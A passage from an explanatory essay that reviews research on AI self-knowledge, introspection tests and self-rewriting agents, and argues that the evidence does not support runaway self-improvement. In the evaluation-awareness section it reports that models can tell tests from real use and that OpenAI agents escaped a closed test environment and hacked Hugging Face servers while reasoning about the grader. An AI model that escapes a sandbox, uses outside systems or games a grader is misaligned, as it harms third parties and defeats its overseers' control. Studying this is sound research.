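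Xie then connected the monitors directly to the program's decisions. The new version did better than the one that did not use them, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). It did not significantly beat a program with no self-monitoring (p = 0.67), and a program of equal size without monitors did about as well. The equal-size comparison is important because self-monitoring usually adds parts to a network, and a bigger network may perform better whatever the extra parts do.

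In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), removing an artificial agent's self-model left its accuracy on the task largely unchanged, but its confidence ratings became no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The self-model had contained information about the agent's performance that the agent hardly needed to do the task.

### Networks that predict their own activity

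A neural network can also learn to model its internal activity while it learns something else. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. They added outputs that had to predict the activity of some of the network's own units, and trained each network to reduce a combined error:

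*L = w*<sub>c</sub>*L*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>s</sub>*L*<sub>s</sub>

*L*<sub>c</sub> is the classification error, *L*<sub>s</sub> is the self-prediction error, and the two weights set how much each counts. The network can reduce *L*<sub>s</sub> by learning to predict its own activity better or by making that activity easier to predict.

The networks became simpler, as measured by the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer and by an estimate of how many parameters the network was effectively using. But they generally didn't become more accurate. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on digits and photographs, and rose slightly on film reviews. When the researchers weighted self-prediction heavily in the smallest digit networks, learning broke down and accuracy collapsed.

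These networks became easier to model partly by becoming simpler. That can be useful, since a simpler network is less likely to memorise accidents of its training data, but it fits poorly with the expectation that self-knowledge will produce ever greater complexity and power.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that the main benefit may be social, because a system that is easier to predict is easier to cooperate with. Farrell and Ziman (2024) found some support for this in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They gave artificial agents a simplified model of their own attention. These agents were better at judging what other agents were attending to, had attention that other agents could judge more easily, and did better at a painting task done in pairs. Extra network complexity did not explain the improvement. The chimpanzees that recognised themselves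 also did better on social tasks, but in this experiment the researchers had added the self-model.

### Language models that predict their own success

The clearest recent gain in ability comes from language models. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, trained models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, which is a standard method. They also asked each model to predict how often it would solve a problem, how long a correct answer would be and which mathematical ideas would help, and rewarded accurate predictions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, for three sizes of the same family of models:

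| Model size (parameters) | Standard training | With self-prediction | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.5% | 49.5% | 7.0 | 12% |
| 8 billion | 51.2% | 55.7% | 4.5 | 9% |
| 14 billion | 56.8% | 60.6% | 3.8 | 9% |

Models trained with self-prediction were also more accurate after the same amount of training time, so extra computing does not explain the gain. One version used its predictions to skip problems it would always or never solve and to cut off answers that ran too long. It reached the standard method's accuracy 1.28 times as fast.

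This is good evidence that training metacognition can make a language model more capable. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge. A model learns about itself by predicting its own success rate, but predicting which ideas lead to correct answers is closer to learning mathematics. The gain in points also shrinks as the models get larger. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that more capable models benefit more from self-knowledge.

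Other researchers have improved reasoning simply by prompting models to reflect on their work, according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey that considers metacognition a possible route to self-improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model may have information about the quality of its answer and still not reliably act on it, which is consistent with Xie's result.

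### A network that experiments on itself

The system in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, August 2026) comes closer than any of the robots to the machine in the popular claim, which understands its own design. It disturbs parts of its own neural network, records how its performance changes, and learns to predict the effects of disturbances it has not tried. As the number of experiments on pairs of parts rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.034 to 0.015. The system learned which parts were critical and which could stand in for one another, but did not reliably find parts that work well only in combination.

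Tomaszewski then let the system use this knowledge to choose changes to its structure. Its choices fell short of the best possible ones by 32 percent less than random choices did. However, a simpler method that just stored the results of past experiments did about as well. On one set of clothing images, the self-model helped choose repairs to a damaged network. On a harder set of photographs with a larger network, it was no better than using the same effort to test repairs directly.

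It is hard to tell how this approach would scale. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test, before counting larger combinations, so a large system would need to choose its experiments well. The Cornell robot benefited from doing so, but Tomaszewski's method for picking informative pairs was no more efficient than picking them at random. A general AI might do much better, because it could read the research on networks like itself, form a theory of why a part matters and write new training code. None of these small systems could do any of that, so their modest gains do not put a limit on what such an AI could achieve.

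Their successes are equally poor evidence for runaway improvement, because none of the self-models included the learning process. The Cornell robot modeled its legs but not the program that searched for gaits, and Tomaszewski's system modeled the parts of a network but not the method for studying them.

None of the experiments gave a machine an equally good model of a different machine. The Cornell group thought its method could also be used to investigate damaged structures and biological networks. If it works as well on those, the robot's advantage came from being able to test its own legs whenever it needed to, and an engineer with the same access could have learned just as much.

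## Measurements of self-knowledge in language models

Engineers deliberately gave the Cornell robot and its successors a self-model. Nobody did this for language models, yet they talk fluently about themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him. This is weak evidence that it did, because a language model learns from human writing, much of it about people's thoughts and feelings, and can produce such a sentence whether or not anything inside it matches the words.

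Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. Many chatbots learn to deny having thoughts, so their denials are no better evidence than their claims to have them. Researchers have therefore looked for questions about a model that have checkable answers and that the model could not answer just by repeating its training data.

### Knowing what one is

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), with more than 13,000 questions about what a model is and what situation it is in. Some ask the model to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell a test from a real conversation. Others give an instruction that the model can follow only if it knows something about itself. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

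Laine and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chatbots developers had made by training those models further. The chatbots did no better on tests of general knowledge but did better on the dataset, so their training as assistants had apparently taught them what they were.

Those models are now outdated, and newer ones recognise tests often enough to worry their developers. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that its recent models can tell training from real use. They also describe a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and kept hacking into servers of the company Hugging Face while reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grader.

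However, recognising a test may not take much self-knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 37 open models, this ability depended on training to follow instructions, not on model size. The models mostly responded to the format of benchmark questions, which a model could recognise without knowing anything about itself.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might know a fact about itself only because someone told it, as people know their blood type. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model had knowledge about itself that an equally well-informed outsider lacked. For example, they asked each model whether its answer to a certain prompt would be an even number, or what the second letter of its answer would be. The model had to reply without writing out the answer first.

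Each model trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and then took a test with kinds of prompt that were not in its training. A second model trained on the same facts about the first and tried to predict it too. The table gives the accuracy of two models at predicting themselves and each other:

| Behaviour to predict | Llama 70B's predictions | GPT-4o's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
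| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability cannot explain why Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did. More training examples hardly helped GPT-4o, whose accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent, though the further training did not include self-prediction.

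The models predicted their own behaviour well only when the answers were short. They did no better than simple guessing when predicting, for example, the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer when a user asked if they were sure. Llama predicted its own behaviour on this task with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

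*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can just because the two models differ. Suppose a model says "cat" more often than other models do when asked to name an animal. If it predicts that every model will say "cat", it will be right about itself more often than about the others, without introspecting.

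Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models had an advantage in predicting their own behavior even without special training. GPT-5.2 could also partly predict the outcome of its longer reasoning, as its prediction of its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma was closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. But skill at one task did not carry over to others, and newer models were not always better. At predicting a particular word of a reply, Llama 3.3 70B scored 60.4 percent, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 42.6 percent.

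Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about behaviour that matters more to users, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. They tested models from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine sets of situations. The correlation between a model's predictions about itself and its actual behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed the model the exact test questions. But the model's answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with its own behaviour, and other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with it.

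The models seemed to have information about how AI assistants behave, but little about how they themselves differed. They also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and Naphade. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have access to its next answer because it is already computing that answer, but that nothing inside it records how often it does something across thousands of conversations. An engineer who wants to improve a model mostly needs to know about such long-run patterns, such as which problems it tends to get wrong. A model could learn these patterns from a log of its behaviour, but so could anyone else, and in the experiment a separate model predicted behaviour from the log better than the model that had produced it.

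### Habits nobody described

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe a habit they had learned only from examples. They trained models to prefer risky gambles, without describing the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write code with security holes called their code insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They also used a game, as Betley's group had, in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word. The models' descriptions matched the trained habit in 100 percent of answers about risk, 82 percent of those about code and about 70 percent of those about the game. A tiny adjustment to a single layer of the network produced nearly as many matches.

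Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity had the same effect, which suggests a less impressive explanation. A pattern that pushes a model toward risk could make it both choose the risky gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without any self-examination. The patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and when the researchers used the risk pattern to elicit descriptions of insecure code, only about 20 percent of the answers fitted. The models had apparently learned separate facts about each habit rather than general self-knowledge.

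Models' reports about themselves can still be informative. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models to behave harmfully, then trained them to stop. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training and less harmful after the second.

### Injected concepts

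Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly by changing what was going on inside a model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the method, concept injection:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer of the network.
2. Subtract the average activity for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
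3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into its activity, and in some trials add the pattern.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the injected concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injecting concepts also did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

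In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the conversation as though the model had written it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. It seemed to be checking what it had been about to say, which could be a useful ability. But when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

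*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the main result in open models and traced part of the mechanism in one of them, Gemma 3 27B. Some features of the network respond to the disturbance and suppress others that would make the model answer no. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity involved in refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

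Even changing the prompt can greatly affect a model's score. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A low score may therefore mean that the test failed to bring out an ability the model had.

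Critics doubt that noticing an injection amounts to introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models often notice that something is wrong without knowing what, and guess something common, such as an apple. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made a small Llama model more likely to answer "yes" even when asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

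Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injection in these trials. The models still could not tell the prompt from an injection when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude model Lindsey had used. They also note that a simple rule could report tampering whenever some internal number crossed a threshold. Such a rule might always be right without understanding its own state.

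The smoke alarm comparison does not fit every result, because the Qwen model could sometimes identify which of nine concepts was present. With the document in its prompt, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, about a third of what it would need to be right every time. An engineer would need far more information than that to repair a network.

### Indicators of consciousness

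These experiments don't show whether a model feels anything. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) set aside models' statements about themselves, because models learn to imitate human descriptions of experience. They instead listed 14 properties from the main scientific theories of consciousness, each of which a conscious system should have if the theory it comes from is right. Global workspace theory, for example, implies that the shared workspace has limited capacity. Higher-order theories imply that the system monitors its own perceptions and separates reliable ones from noise.

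An assessor then examines how a system works to see which of the properties it has. A system with more of them is more likely to be conscious, but no particular number proves it. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with all or most of the properties. Their follow-up, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), keeps the same approach. Lindsey's results are relevant to the higher-order theories, but if Singh and colleagues are right, the results show only that the models react to their internal states, not that they represent them.

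The method assumes that the right computations would be enough for consciousness. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, disputes this in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). A program can run on many different computers, but Seth argues that what a brain does is much harder to separate from what it is made of. Neurons also have to keep themselves alive, and he thinks experience may depend on the brain's work of predicting and regulating a living body, and ultimately on metabolism. If so, a computer could have all 14 properties without being conscious.

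Defenders of the method can reply that nobody has shown why metabolism should matter, and that a sufficiently detailed artificial neuron might do everything consciousness requires. The dispute is open, but neither answer supports the popular claim. Seth thinks people expect consciousness to arrive with intelligence mainly because the two go together in humans. If he is right, a machine could become superintelligent without becoming conscious. Engineers could build a conscious machine of quite modest ability if Butlin and Long's assumption is right.

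### Which appears first

Wright expected self-awareness to come first and improvement to follow. The clearest measurement of the order found the reverse. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences that the researchers had set at random. A character choosing a washing machine might, for instance, care more about noise than price. They then asked the model how much each feature mattered, a question it had never trained on. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

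| Point in training | Choices match the hidden preferences | Self-reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model became good at the task well before it could describe what it was doing. Its skill improved only slightly as its self-knowledge improved a great deal. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their preferences accurately. A large Gemma model showed no such delay, so skill does not always come well before self-knowledge.

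The order also depends on which kind of self-knowledge researchers measure. The developers of the Olmo models publish versions from every stage of training. Fornasiere and colleagues found that an Olmo model could already locate random noise in its own activity after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model could not reliably detect injected concepts until preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

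The next stage trains the model on problems with checkable answers, which usually improves its reasoning. The developers had already scheduled this stage, and the model's awareness of injected concepts did not cause it to begin. So although that awareness came just before a gain in ability, the order does not support the popular claim. There is also evidence of influence in the other direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case in which training aimed at ability made a model remark much more often that it was being tested.

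Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what an Olmo model could report with the information available inside it. They altered the model's activity at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Before any training, a simple outside program could already identify the sentence from the model's activity much more often than chance. Early in pretraining, the program was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 percent of the time, no better than random guessing. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. The alteration left an obvious trace from the start, and the model only had to learn to read it, so its later success need not mean that it could inspect anything subtler.

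Whether self-knowledge seems to appear suddenly depends partly on the scoring. Hahami and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama on finding an injection among ten sentences, where guessing gives 10 percent:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy at the best setting | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 14.4% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 16.8% |

Averaged across settings, introspection has barely begun a slow rise with model size, though the best setting alone would suggest that it appears abruptly between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Among larger models the trend is uneven. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but performance among the others did not closely follow ability. Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable gain in self-knowledge from small models to frontier ones, though their data could not rule out a small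 gain.

None of these studies found a rise in self-knowledge that led to a jump in ability, but they could easily have missed one. To see which changed first, researchers would need to measure both at frequent intervals while training a frontier model, and nobody appears to have done that.

### Does better self-knowledge improve anything else?

If self-knowledge makes a model more capable, training it should raise other scores too. Hahami and colleagues taught models to locate injections in their own activity and then gave them MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, and Winogrande, a test of common sense:

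| Model | Locating injections | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, before | 9.6% | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 1B, after | 60.6% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama 8B, before | 16.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| Llama 8B, after | 28.3% | 67.7% | 74.0% |

The smaller model became six times as good at locating injections, but its scores on the two general tests did not really improve. Its accuracy at judging which of two injections was stronger, a task it had not trained on, rose from 30.2 to 47.8 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Binder's self-prediction training similarly improved one closely related task in the Situational Awareness Dataset but made no consistent difference to the rest. Atkinson and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter model's self-reports much more accurate by training only its earlier layers, but this did not improve its choices.

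By contrast, Kim and colleagues' models got better at mathematics when they also learned to predict their own success at it. That training was about the task itself, so what the models learned was useful for doing it. Detecting that someone has tampered with the fourth sentence doesn't help a model answer common-sense questions. MMLU may also be a poor test of whether introspection helps, since it mostly measures knowledge. The benefits might appear instead in long projects, where a model has to detect its own confusion and change its approach.

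Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that the training changed that behaviour, so the models ended up partly describing what they used to be like. A machine that rewrote itself would face this problem after every revision, and would have to study its new version much as an outside engineer would.

Nobody appears to have tested whether training in introspection makes a language model better at AI research. In all these experiments, the researchers scored the model's replies against answers they could check independently. None of the experiments asked a model to tell its engineers something useful about its design that they did not already know, which the popular claim requires a model to do.

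## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

A program can change its own workings without being able to explain them. Researchers can therefore test self-improvement directly by giving a program access to its own code and measuring how much it improves.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University planned Eurisko, the best-known early attempt, in 1976. He had already written AM, a program that found mathematical concepts by making small changes to ones it had. AM relied on heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next, and it stalled because it could not invent new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat meant Eurisko to experiment on its own heuristics as well as on concepts.

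Getting a program to rewrite its own heuristics proved harder than expected, as Lenat (1983) explained in *EURISKO*. A small change to the code for a mathematical concept often gives another sensible concept, but a similar change to a heuristic almost always made it useless. Lenat therefore split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as when to use it and what to do, so that changing one part usually gave a meaningful variant. Heuristics could then create and alter other heuristics. For example, multiplying numbers was quick, but the inverse operation, finding all their factors, was slow. From a couple of such cases, Eurisko produced the rule that if a program needs an inverse operation even once, it should usually look for a fast way to compute it.

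Eurisko became famous for winning a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. The program then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns to the 1981 national tournament. Eurisko won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The organisers changed the game's rules, but a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Some of the program's general design rules from 1981 still worked, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs.

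Lenat described Eurisko's discoveries as loopholes in the game, with little application to real warships. He also intervened about every 12 hours during the 1,300 hours the program ran, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent.

In about 500 hours of running in mathematics, Eurisko produced 200 interesting new concepts, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled it, but Lenat reported that this had "always resulted in bugs", partly because the program did not know enough about programming. It also needed new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject. According to the forum LessWrong, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

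For decades, outsiders could not check how much Eurisko had done. Lenat kept the source code private and later said he had no copy. After his death in 2023, a programmer found it in public archives, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Anyone can now run the version posted online as seveno4's *EURISKO*. There is little doubt about the tournament wins. The journalist George Johnson described the 1981 victory in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* and mentioned that Lenat had helped. But rerunning the code would not settle how much credit the program deserves, because Lenat's regular pruning was part of the method.

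### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have the programming skill that Eurisko lacked. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used them in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to build a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The system rewrites its scaffold, the ordinary program code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working:

1. The system starts with one coding agent, which has a simple scaffold with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
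2. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents that score well and have few working offspring have the best chance.
3. Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
4. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
5. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

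After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in Python software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These results are from 2025 and used models that are now badly outdated. The improvements were sensible engineering, such as viewing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

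Some of the gain came from choosing agents that happened to suit the test. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to select agents, and by 16.5 on the full benchmark. The model that proposed improvements also received the hidden tests for failed tasks, although Zhang and colleagues found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

The comparison runs are more informative than the headline scores, because they switch off one part of the system at a time:

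| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, so that the editor never improved, the system still achieved about 60 percent of the full gain. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 10 or 11 points. With improved editors, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the editor stayed the same. This is some evidence that one improvement can make the next one easier. However, the full run cost about twice as much as the comparison runs, and the SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on one run of each version.

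The version without an archive also edited itself but hardly improved. It could not go back to an earlier agent, so a bad change made every later improvement harder. Self-editing therefore helped only when the system had a large collection of alternatives to return to, a process that looks more like natural selection than a mind redesigning itself.

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench in 80 rounds, an average of about 0.4 points a round. Progress was uneven, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. When the editor never improved, the gains soon tapered off. The full system kept improving for longer, but Zhang and colleagues left open whether it would have continued to improve in a longer run.

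The language model, the tests and the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed. The scaffold evolved for SWE-bench also worked well with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19 percent with the original scaffold to 59.5 percent. But the scaffold evolved for Polyglot, where the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one point when Zhang and colleagues tried it with two Claude models. That scaffold may mostly have compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

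### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improved part of the process that trains its own underlying model, Gemini. It maintains a population of programs that might solve a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications.

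Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one of the routines for this 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a better scheduling rule, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

These savings are valuable to a company as large as Google, but they are far from runaway improvement. A routine that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that saves 1 percent of training time, the routine took up about a twentieth of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5 percent. If AlphaEvolve found another 1 percent saving every round, it would need 69 rounds to halve the training time. Faster training also doesn't automatically make the next Gemini better at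 finding savings, though Google could use the time it saves to train a stronger model.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine had many successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how promising their whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores whether agents can decide which changes to keep by inspecting the code, without test scores.

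The successor most relevant to an intelligence explosion can also edit the method it uses to improve itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined two agents in one program, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. Both agents began as very simple programs, and each full run lasted 100 rounds.

Accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71 percent. The starting agent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format. But when the original meta agent made all the changes, median accuracy was still zero after 100 rounds, so self-editing made much more difference here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Self-editing did not clearly beat human engineering, because a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59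 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general. They froze meta agents that had practised on paper review and on designing rewards for robots, then gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. Their graders agreed with human experts 63 percent of the time, while the original meta agent still scored zero. This is the best evidence so far that a program can improve its own ability to make improvements and that the improved ability carries over to a different kind of task.

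It is much weaker evidence of runaway growth. When Zhang and colleagues let experienced hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task, they reached 64 percent. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experienced meta agents had already reached 63 percent in 50 rounds without editing themselves. Practice elsewhere seems to have helped them reach about the same plateau sooner.

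That plateau may be partly due to the task, since a human-designed grader scored only 67 percent. A hyperagent that started from that grader reached 70 percent. The underlying model, the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

The company Weco AI ran a similar experiment on an agent that does AI research (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). The system started with a simplified version of the company's agent. Over eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Every version had the same budget, so the gains did not come from extra spending during the tests.

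The accepted rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. After two early successes, progress slowed to an uneven pace of roughly one improvement every 16 proposals. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, but the version from step 47 beat the final agent on two of them, so the last two accepted rewrites did not help everywhere.

Weco's human-built agent proposed every change in this run, so the agent doing the rewriting did not itself improve. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, named after the point at which a reaction sustains itself. They started from the step-47 agent and ran another 50 steps of improvement, three times with the human-built agent proposing the changes and three times with the step-47 agent rewriting itself. If self-improvement compounds, the step-47 agent should do better than the human-built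 one.

On average, the runs ended at 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, which might mean that the self-improved agent worked faster. But three runs each were too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They thought a decisive test would be too expensive.

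### Changing the model itself

All these scaffolds ran on language models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed. A defender of the intelligence explosion hypothesis could reasonably object that this leaves out the most important part, since most of a system's ability is in its weights.

Programs that play against themselves have long updated their own weights. In 2017, DeepMind's programs reached superhuman skill at Go and chess this way. But as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*, people designed the learning algorithms, which stayed fixed. The programs therefore became much better at the games but no better at learning.

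*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could improve both an agent's scaffold and the weights of its underlying model. Five frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were each asked to improve an agent built on a much smaller model. Each had 24 hours, four graphics chips and $100 to spend on help from a teacher model. The agent initially averaged 1.1 percent across five kinds of task. Astra raised this to 31.2 percent, compared with 37.4 percent for a reference system.

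In runs that improved the agent, the first version the researcher model tested on new tasks typically produced about three-quarters of the total gain, and in 25 of 28 such runs it was the largest single step. In longer runs, later versions were less than half as likely to set a new record in the second half of the work as in the first. Xiao and colleagues concluded that current models can make a strong first improvement but cannot yet reliably use feedback from the improved system to make the next one. A researcher model given weeks instead of a day might do better, especially at training, which takes time.

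Averaged over the submitted systems, better scaffolds raised the score by 15.7 points, and training the weights added another 4.9. On coding tasks, every model that Astra trained did worse in Astra's checks than the untrained one, so it never submitted trained weights.

Improvements to one part could also spoil improvements to another. In one of Astra's runs, the trained model solved five more tasks than the untrained one. Astra then revised the scaffold, and the trained model solved four fewer. After Astra retrained it for the new scaffold, it was ahead again, by four tasks.

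Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) suggest in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that gains flatten because the set of changes a coding agent can reach stays the same. As long as it does, they argue, the agent gets diminishing returns from revising its work, and it can escape them only if the set grows. More copies of the agent do not necessarily help. When the researchers ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks, there were 23 tasks that most of the agents failed and at least one that all of them failed. The researchers have proposed an experiment to test their argument but have not run it.

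If they are right, a flattening curve with a frozen model is weak evidence about a system that could train a better model for itself. The curves in *CoEvoBench* are more relevant to that case because the researcher models could change a model's weights. But they were training a small model rather than their own successor, so better results did not make the researcher models more capable. Nobody has yet published an experiment in which a frontier model retrains itself for many rounds and each new version takes over the research.

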